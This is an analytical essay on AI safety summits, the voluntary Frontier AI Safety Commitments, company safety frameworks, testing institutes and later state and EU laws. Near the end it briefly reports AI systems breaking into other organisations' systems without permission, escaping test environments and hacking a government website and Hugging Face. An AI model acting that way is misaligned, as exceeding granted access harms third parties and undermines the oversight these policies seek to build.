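People might remain just as worried about AI but demand less regulation, so opinion on rules matters as much as worry. In early 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, YouGov found that 41% of Americans wanted AI "much more regulated" and 30% "somewhat more". This large majority remained after two summits whose voluntary promises, according to critics, had eased the pressure. The promises may still have weakened support for stricter rules without changing support for regulation in general, as similar pledges did in experiments on environmental policy. A poll question about "more" regulation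 would not show that.

None of these polls measures over time whether people trust AI companies to police themselves. The British tracker comes closest, measuring whether people generally trust various organisations to act in their best interest. Trust in social media companies was 33% in 2024 and had not changed for three surveys. Trust in the government rose from 31% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, but voters had replaced the government in July 2024, just before the interviews began, so the AI summits probably don't explain the rise.

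Even widespread worry may produce little pressure. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. Edelman would have called this quiescence. Reassuring symbols may explain it, but these voters may instead think that nobody can prevent extinction, or care more about this month's rent.

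That changed, at least for a while, in September 2026, when several people in the AI industry warned publicly about its dangers. The New Delhi summit had taken place seven months earlier, and the Geneva summit was nine months away. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of such warnings. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans in a new poll saw a moderate risk of that outcome. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and was hopeful about scientific advances.

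The September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. The second figure comes closest to measuring public opinion of self-regulation, and it suggests that voluntary promises had not satisfied the public. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that people were much more worried about humans using AI to hurt others than about AI itself. Ministers at the Seoul summit had named both dangers, but governments were no longer naming either by the New Delhi summit.

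The 73% and the 36% of late 2024 come from different pollsters using different wording, so they don't show that fear doubled. Pollsters also asked these questions because the warnings were in the news, which catches opinion at its most excited. The climate surveys suggest that some of the rise will fade. But the episode shows that people can react much more strongly to explicit warnings from insiders than they ever visibly did to a declaration.

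*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with researchers at the University of Chicago. Eight in ten Americans wanted their government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that people had little confidence in either political party to manage the technology. Three years after the Bletchley summit, most Americans did not believe their own politicians were handling the danger.

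## What AI companies did after signing

Whether those Americans were right to doubt depends partly on what the developers did. Someone who mistrusts politicians could still reasonably worry less about AI if the companies had limited themselves. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit are the best test of whether they did, because named companies made specific promises with a deadline.

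### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 21 May 2024. AGORA (2024), an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text, which has an opening pledge and eight numbered paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What each company promised | What it left to its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit | How its approach "may evolve" later |
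| I | Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release | Whether to consider tests by outsiders |
| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check whether a model has crossed them | Where to set the thresholds |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | Which precautions to take |
| IV | Say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
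| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to invest |
| VI | Keep these promises and give staff the responsibility and resources to do so | Who checks |
| VII | Tell the public how it is carrying them out | What is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its models | Whether to involve any |

The most demanding promise, in paragraph IV, is to hold back a dangerous model. In the UK government's press release, Bengio welcomed it as a commitment to "halt their models where they present extreme risks". But a company that sets its own limit also decides whether a model has crossed it and whether its precautions are good enough.

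The signatories also left themselves two ways to avoid their commitments. They can change their approach to any of the eight paragraphs as the science develops, as long as they publish their reasons. The commitments cover only frontier AI, so a company can exempt a model by declaring it less capable than the leading ones.

Finally, the companies reaffirmed a list of good practices. These include attacking their own models to find weaknesses, reporting publicly on what the models can and can't do, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The list's eight items match promises that companies had made to the White House in 2023.

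### Who published a framework

Four more companies signed after the Seoul summit, bringing the total to 20 by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. That was the date of the last update to the UK government's list of signatories, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks which signatories have published safety frameworks. In early 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with a framework, six without one, and two that had published something else.

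| | Signed in May 2024 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Had not published one | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung described its safety policy for AI that runs on a user's own device. Both had signed a pledge to publish a framework, though they could argue that they had no frontier model to write about. xAI's framework was only a draft.

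The count has barely changed since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, names the same 12 companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), in a version current in October 2026, still counts eight of the 20 signatories as having broken the pledge, including all three Chinese companies. That figure comes from METR's list, so it is not an independent check and could miss a framework published during 2026. It also doesn't show that the Chinese companies take no precautions. The same paper describes a separate December 2024 pledge in which 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to assess their models before release.

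OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul commitments, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), so the commitments can explain at most nine of the 12 frameworks. They may explain only seven, since Magic and NVIDIA signed late and may already have been planning to do what the commitments required.

Companies also copy one another. Anthropic (2026) claims that its September 2023 policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months. Meta or Amazon might also have copied these policies without a summit.

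However, the timing suggests that the Seoul commitments influenced companies. In August 2024, METR had only three signatories' policies to compare, but by early 2025 seven more of the original 16 had published one. The other pressures on companies, such as the G7 code of conduct, did not require a published framework by February 2025. The Seoul deadline therefore probably led several companies to publish frameworks that they would otherwise have published later or not at all. But a large company can easily publish a document, so whether the frameworks constrained these companies depends on what they wrote.

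### What the frameworks contain

In December 2025, METR checked the 12 frameworks for the main elements of the Seoul text. Nine contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine set conditions for stopping a model's release, and eight set conditions for stopping its development. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three elements, so six of the 20 signatories had written down everything that paragraphs II and IV require. Cohere's framework had none of them.

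METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strong it was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) went further by scoring each framework on 65 criteria, based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The study was done for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

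The scores are low partly because the field is young, while aviation has had decades to develop its methods. It is fairer to compare the scores with what AI companies have already accepted. A framework that combined the best provision any of the 12 companies had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The companies did worst on some of the points that matter most to the Seoul commitments. None scored 25% or more for defining how much risk it would tolerate. They tended to describe intolerable risks with words such as "severe", which an outsider can't measure. Most wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and none promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. They did better at describing how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. Outsiders can therefore usually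 learn what process a company will follow, but not what level of danger would make it stop.

In the British press release, GovAI director Ben Garfinkel expected the commitments to help the public judge whether each company was doing enough. Stelling and colleagues think the frameworks are more useful to the companies, as tools for improving their own methods, than to outsiders who want to hold them to account.

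These scores call for caution because the researchers graded documents, so a careless company with a good writer would score better than a careful one that publishes little. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third. SaferAI's staff include Siméon Campos, who criticised the Paris summit for neglecting safety. Other graders rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% as SaferAI but gave Meta 5% instead of 21%.

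The graders do agree that the general standard is low. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories nine days after the Paris summit opened. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. It judged that ten had failed to fulfil every part of the pledge, including Meta and xAI, although both had published documents. Both graders want stricter rules, so they may mark harshly. METR is a friendlier judge, since it proposed this kind of policy in 2023 and worked with Anthropic on the first one, but its checklist also shows many gaps.

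Some companies have also weakened their frameworks, often without explaining why. xAI's draft framework of early 2025 contained specific thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded these thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them, according to Stelling and colleagues. METR still counts xAI among the companies with thresholds, because the final version has numerical ones that xAI "may utilize". xAI was free to change a draft, but paragraph II was meant for exactly this case, in which a model exceeds a threshold, and xAI changed its thresholds rather than the model.

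### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it beat rival models on standard tests by "meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card that day, although developers usually release one with a new model to describe its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests.

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the missing report as an apparent breach of promises Google had made at the White House, to the G7 and in Seoul. A Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a model card was "forthcoming", but did not say whether government testers had seen the model. The next day Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, told the news site TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental".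 Days earlier, according to TIME, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card did not mention outside testing, according to the timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by PauseAI, the campaign group that later organised the complaint. On 28 April Google added 17 pages of detail. Google reported that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking, and said that outsiders had tested it, without naming them.

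On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), their open letter demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. One signatory, the former defence secretary Des Browne, warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated the commitments as optional.

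Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the British AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model. It told TIME that the others included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had given the British institute the model only after the release.

PauseAI argued that Google had explicitly broken paragraph VIII by not saying whether governments were involved, and had broken the spirit of paragraph I, on assessing risks before release. In Google's defence on both points, the signatories set no date for reporting on individual models and agreed to consider outside tests only "as appropriate". Google also disclosed who had tested the model, but only after five months and a letter from parliament.

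The British institute received the model after the public did, so nothing it found could have delayed the release. That matters more than the report appearing three weeks late, which may do no harm by itself. Google had given the institute earlier Gemini models, so the company knew how to arrange such tests.

The dispute also gives some support to the summits' defenders. The parliamentarians could quote a text that Google had signed, and the pressure led Google to disclose something it had not told Fortune's reporters in April. Without the promise, no company would have had to explain itself. But the disclosure came too late to change the model.

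Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. PauseAI's director in Britain, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the campaign had singled out Google because DeepMind is based in London. OpenAI released a research tool, Deep Research, in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later. It published no report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", and the signatories had written the same kind of exemption into the Seoul text. Safety researchers criticised Meta's model card for Llama 4 as too brief. By the end of August, xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, although it had promised in its own framework to share test results.

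### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was the first safety framework. It consisted of conditional promises. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before releasing it.

That policy did change Anthropic's conduct. In May 2025, as it prepared to launch Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold, so it switched on the stricter safeguards as a precaution, including software that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the cost was reasonable. This is the clearest example here of a company accepting a burden because of its own framework, but the framework predates the Seoul commitments by eight months.

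On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of the policy and dropped its promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version separates the precautions Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from the stronger ones it thinks the whole industry needs. Its plans for improving safety are now "public goals" that it will grade itself on, rather than "hard commitments".

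Anthropic gave three reasons. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

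The political climate had also turned against regulation, especially in Washington, and governments had not stepped in as Anthropic had hoped. Finally, one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards the most dangerous models need. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

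Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet. It said this would have undermined the intention of the policy, and to its credit, it changed the promise openly. It also committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to having independent experts review those reports in certain circumstances, although it said its current models did not yet require such a review.

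Critics can read the same announcement less generously, since Anthropic wrote that it was changing the policy "before we reach these higher levels" of capability. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and the company withdrew its promise as that moment approached. The ambiguity of the tests could equally have been a reason for more caution, as it was with Claude Opus 4. A company that grades its own progress towards its own goals also faces less pressure than one that has to hold back a product.

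It is unclear whether the Seoul text allows the change. Anthropic published its reasons, as the signatories had agreed to do whenever their approach changed. On a strict reading, only the methods may change, and a company must still not develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risk below its threshold. But the signatories allowed changes to their approach "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", and the promise to hold back a dangerous model is in paragraph IV.

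Anthropic's first reason is also a problem for the other signatories. All of them agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic, with the highest-rated framework and more than two years of practice, concluded that the science often doesn't allow a definite answer. If that is right, other companies' thresholds are probably no easier to apply.

In Seoul in 2024, 20 companies promised to hold back dangerous models, which could have answered the objection that one company can't stop alone. Anthropic did not mention Seoul or any other summit in its announcement. It said the idea behind its policy had influenced laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice, and it called for action by governments and the rest of the industry. If Anthropic had believed that the Seoul commitments bound its competitors, it would have had less reason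 to drop its own promise.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions 3.1 and 3.2 in April 2026, 3.3 in May and 3.4 by November. There had been only four versions between September 2023 and May 2025. Judging by the numbering, the recent revisions seem to be adjustments rather than another overhaul, but members of the public who want to know what Anthropic currently promises have to check often.

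### An older set of promises

Companies' 2023 promises to the White House help show whether the Seoul record is typical. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these promises into 30 specific points and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories had kept them. Two researchers scored each company independently, agreed in about three quarters of cases, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

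The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year later than most, scored lowest at 13%. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

The same six companies did better on the Seoul commitments:

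| | Six members of the Frontier Model Forum | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| White House promises, average score from Wang and colleagues | 74.4% | 40.7% (ten companies) |
| Published a Seoul framework, according to METR | 6 of 6 | 6 of 14 |
| Average score for the framework, from the figures of Stelling and colleagues | 24% | 14% (six companies) |

One explanation is that the six had more to lose, because they are famous and governments were already considering laws that would apply to them. But they may already have been doing most of these things, as Wang and colleagues suspect the earliest signatories were. Some of the other companies, such as Palantir, largely use models that others have trained, so promises about protecting model weights hardly applied to them. The forum also publishes guidance on writing safety frameworks, which may have helped its members.

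Scores varied widely between promises. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government, through their testing agreements with the American AI Safety Institute. The average score for protecting model weights was 22.9% in the study's detailed results but 17% in its summary, and 11 companies scored zero. The average score for paying outsiders who report flaws was 34.4%.

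Security is a special case, because a company that described its defences in detail would help thieves. The companies had also promised to do most of these things but not to prove that they had, so a low score may mean only that a company did not publish what it did. Like the Seoul gradings, the study does not show what companies would have done without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they did about it and whether they changed anything because of it. No government required such reports in 2023, or in Seoul a year later.

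### Which promises held

The leading developers kept the promises that mainly required them to write something down. They published frameworks, most of them by the deadline, and named the dangers they would test for. This was probably new for up to nine companies, and it gave parliamentarians a standard to quote and legislators a model for later laws. But it took little effort, and many of the smaller signatories did not do it.

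The companies only partly kept their promise to set thresholds. Vague wording lets a company avoid admitting that it has crossed a threshold. Some of the vagueness is honest, since Anthropic's trouble with biological tests suggests that clear thresholds are hard to write. But that difficulty doesn't explain why xAI removed specific thresholds it had already written.

Companies put off public reporting and outside testing when these would have delayed a release. Google, OpenAI and xAI all released products before publishing safety reports, and Google did so before the British institute had seen the model. Waiting would have delayed them by a few weeks in a close race, which is a real disadvantage but a small one compared with abandoning a model.

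The promise to hold back a dangerous model would have constrained companies the most, but it is the least dependable. Fourteen of the 20 signatories never wrote down complete conditions for doing so, and Anthropic, one of the six that did, has since withdrawn its promise to pause. It is hard to know whether the Seoul text has ever stopped a release, because a company that holds back a model for safety does not need to mention what it signed.

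## What the summits left behind in institutions and law

Companies can change their own promises, as Anthropic did, but they can't change a statute or close a government laboratory. The argument that summits constrain developers in stages therefore depends heavily on what governments did after the signings. Governments set up bodies to test AI models and paid for a shared scientific report, and several legislatures later required safety frameworks by law. The summits' share of the credit depends partly on whether this work had begun without them.

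### Testers who need permission

The British government created a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million in the spring of 2023, and at Bletchley that November Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The institute's budget for 2025–26 was about £66 million, while Congress gave its American counterpart $10 million in 2024. When Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, he said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It kept studying cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so the renaming changed less than it seemed to.

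The American institute changed more. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit. Fifteen months later, Reuters reported that the US delegation to Paris would not include the institute's technical staff. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre was instructed to serve as the industry's main contact in government and to test models under voluntary agreements.

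Neither body began with any right to see a developer's models. The most thorough recent account of the consequences is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee praised the institute's expertise but explained that it is not a regulator. Developers do not have to show it new models before release or tell it about accidents. If the institute's testers consider a model dangerous and the company disagrees, the company does not have to act.

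Developers sometimes act on what the testers find. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these led to changes. Without the institutes, some of those flaws would probably have lasted longer. But OpenAI had its own reasons to fix them, and a one-day repair is a small burden. A finding that required OpenAI to delay a product for months would better test the institutes' influence.

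The institutes' international network has even less power over developers. Nine countries and the EU founded it, and its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the summit hosts had done. Members compare testing methods, which could eventually stop developers from choosing the country with the easiest tests, but they can't order a company to take any test.

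One member, the EU's AI Office, has clearer power than the others to compel developers, but that power did not come from a summit. The Office can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and the European Commission, to which it belongs, can have a dangerous one withdrawn from the market. These powers come from the EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, two and a half years before Bletchley.

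### The scientific report

The International AI Safety Report came out of the summits. Governments at Bletchley asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it, and his team delivered an interim version before the Seoul summit and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Around 100 experts contributed, and some 30 countries nominated advisers. The report summarises the evidence on what AI can do and what might go wrong, and deliberately recommends no policies.

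A developer can therefore ignore the report without breaking any promise. The report can influence developers only through the officials who read it or the people who write it. Bengio also chaired one of the expert groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the same evidence probably informed both documents, although he would have been an obvious choice for the EU group even if he had not worked on the report.

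### How the safety framework became law

Four sets of rules now build on the idea of a safety framework. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments industry news site The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describe the two newest.

| Rules | What the largest developers must do | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents; companies that sign the code must also write a framework and give it to the AI Office | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
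| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Duties similar to California's, and an independent audit every year from 2028 | January 2027 |

The maximum fines are much larger under the EU's AI Act than under the California and New York laws. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion risks a fine of €3 billion. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. Both state laws are aimed at developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a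 first violation is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

Small fines can still matter, because a company that breaks a law has to explain itself to a state attorney general, and its customers' lawyers will notice. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports on a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its AI hacked the company Hugging Face. The lawyers rely mainly on a California computer fraud statute, but they also cite the state's frontier AI law to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the AI acted autonomously.

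California's SB 53 would have applied directly to Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because, unlike the Seoul commitments, it requires developers to publish such a report by the day they release a model.

SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise. The law lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and Anthropic openly changed its own less than eight weeks after the law took effect. Like the Seoul commitments, California's law lets companies write their own limits. It may even encourage weaker limits, because a company that can be fined for departing from its framework has a reason to promise less in it.

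### What the laws owe to the summits

European lawmaking was well under way before any summit, and negotiators were already arguing about general-purpose models in the summer of 2023. The summits more plausibly influenced the code of practice, which independent experts drafted between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The experts could draw on the Seoul commitments and the frameworks that companies had published to meet the deadline. Velasco and colleagues credit the summits, while Anthropic credits its own policy. Both can be right, because the governments in Seoul had borrowed the idea of such frameworks from companies.

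California's first attempt also predates the summits. State senator Scott Wiener published an outline of a frontier AI bill in September 2023, weeks before Bletchley, and introduced the full version, SB 1047, three months before Seoul. That bill already required developers to write a safety protocol. After Newsom vetoed it, Wiener introduced the narrower SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

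The findings at the start of SB 53 show how legislators argued for it. They wrote that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Defenders of the summits expect promises to become rules in this way, but the legislators appealed more to the companies' practice than to anything the companies had signed at the summits.

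The Seoul summit's most likely contribution was to spread the practice of publishing frameworks beyond the first few developers. A legislator who wants to require what Anthropic does can expect its rivals to complain that she is imposing one company's preferences on everyone. That complaint is much harder to make when Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have published frameworks too. New York and Illinois legislated after California, so any influence Seoul had on their laws came mostly through California's.

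I think the summits had a modest influence on these laws and influenced their wording most. Without the summits, Europe would still have its AI Act and California would probably still have passed a transparency law, but the frameworks those laws build on might have been fewer and less alike.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain hosted the first summit but has no such law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the intention that July in the King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation. In November 2024 Kyle said the bill would turn the developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations. The government was therefore planning to follow the staged view of the summits, with voluntary agreements first and law later.

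Two years later, Britain still had no bill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of any power to obtain models, independently verify companies' safety claims, require incident reports or stop a release. The EU already has the power to obtain models, and California already requires incident reports. The MPs recommended targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention on AI safety, which they want Britain to pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

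Less than three weeks after they published, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing in a BBC interview. He argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China and that a British law could lose the country access to the technology, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The interview followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and from MI6, the foreign intelligence service (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

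Reynolds has a point about access. Google launched its Bard chatbot in Britain in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator asked questions. The EU is a much larger market than Britain, so a developer would give up less by leaving Britain out. But California is also a single jurisdiction, and developers did not stop selling there when SB 53 took effect. Many of them have their headquarters in the state, which gives it leverage over them that Britain lacks.

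The government has not been consistent. In October 2026 it proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). That same month, ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). If parliament approves the inspection power and ministers use it, the government would be able to do much of what Reynolds says no single country can do.

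The ministry told Computer Weekly in May 2024 that the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves, which is direct evidence that the summit pledges took the place of the bill, at least for a time. But Sunak had ruled out early regulation before any company signed anything at Bletchley, and a different government has since delayed the bill for reasons that have little to do with the pledges.

The institute, the most admired product of the Bletchley summit, may have indirectly made a binding law less attractive to the government that created it. A minister who fears losing the institute's voluntary access to new models has a reason not to threaten developers with a law. This is only a guess about how officials weigh the risk, because Reynolds spoke of access to AI technology in general, not of the institute.

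### The White House commitment of September 2026

American governments have promised to follow pledges with law before. When companies made their first safety promises to the White House in July 2023, the Biden administration said it would also prepare an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies joined that September, in a round the administration presented as complementing the coming British summit. It issued the order that October, requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety.

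On 29 September 2026 Trump met AI executives at the White House, outside the summit series and without other governments. The meeting is still a close comparison, because the six companies that signed a one-page text with him (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) had all signed the Seoul commitments. The White House called the text the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI.

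The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

| Layer | Who does the work | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own staff | What a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including any attempt to hack other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find |
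| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | The reports of everyone above |

This goes further than the Seoul text, which left outside checks optional. It is weaker on danger, because none of the four layers includes a threshold at which a company must hold back a model. The promise of audits may also be a smaller concession than it seems, because Illinois had ordered large developers to undergo them two months earlier, although not until 2028.

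Trump called the commitment "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that its backers disagreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed a path towards self-regulation but thought that it left other questions about governing frontier AI open. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

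The pressure beforehand was intense. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported models reaching beyond their test environments. An OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website during testing, according to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026). Polls that month found most Americans worried. Even the industry was asking for rules, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described its warnings running into "political intransigence in Washington". Edelman would expect a government to offer a symbol in these conditions.

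### Whether it delayed a law

For a few days in September, the Senate seemed close to acting on AI safety. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

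But the talks were already in trouble. On the 11th, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators were again arguing over how far to go. Five days later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to legislate before the November elections was almost gone. On the 29th, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations were at a standstill. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat working with him, both told them that the committee would not take up a bill before the elections.

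The executives signed later that day, so the signing can't have caused the standstill. But somebody must have drafted the commitment earlier, and senators who knew it was coming may have felt less urgency. Still, the disagreements reporters described were about the bill itself, and an approaching election is enough to explain why senators ran out of time.

A second bill failed that same Tuesday. Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Cruz did. The bill would have given a new safety board access to frontier models at least 45 days before release and the power to set enforceable standards. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz objected that the board would have too much power, and he wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.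 Neither reason depended on the companies' promises, so he would probably have blocked the bill without them.

The response of Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, is better evidence for the critics. Leaving the White House meeting, he resisted calls for regulation and did not commit to drafting a law. Instead, he praised the industry's statement of principles, including its "layers of internal and external review". Within hours of its signing, a leading legislator was using the pledge to answer demands for legislation. The pledge may not have changed his position, since Trump opposed a bill and the two usually agree.

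Either side can quote the text. The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ...", which a bill's sponsors could cite as the companies' consent. If the experiments on environmental pledges are a guide, the commitment will help a law that requires outside audits, because companies have said they will accept them. It will do more harm to proposals like Warner's, which go well beyond anything the companies offered.

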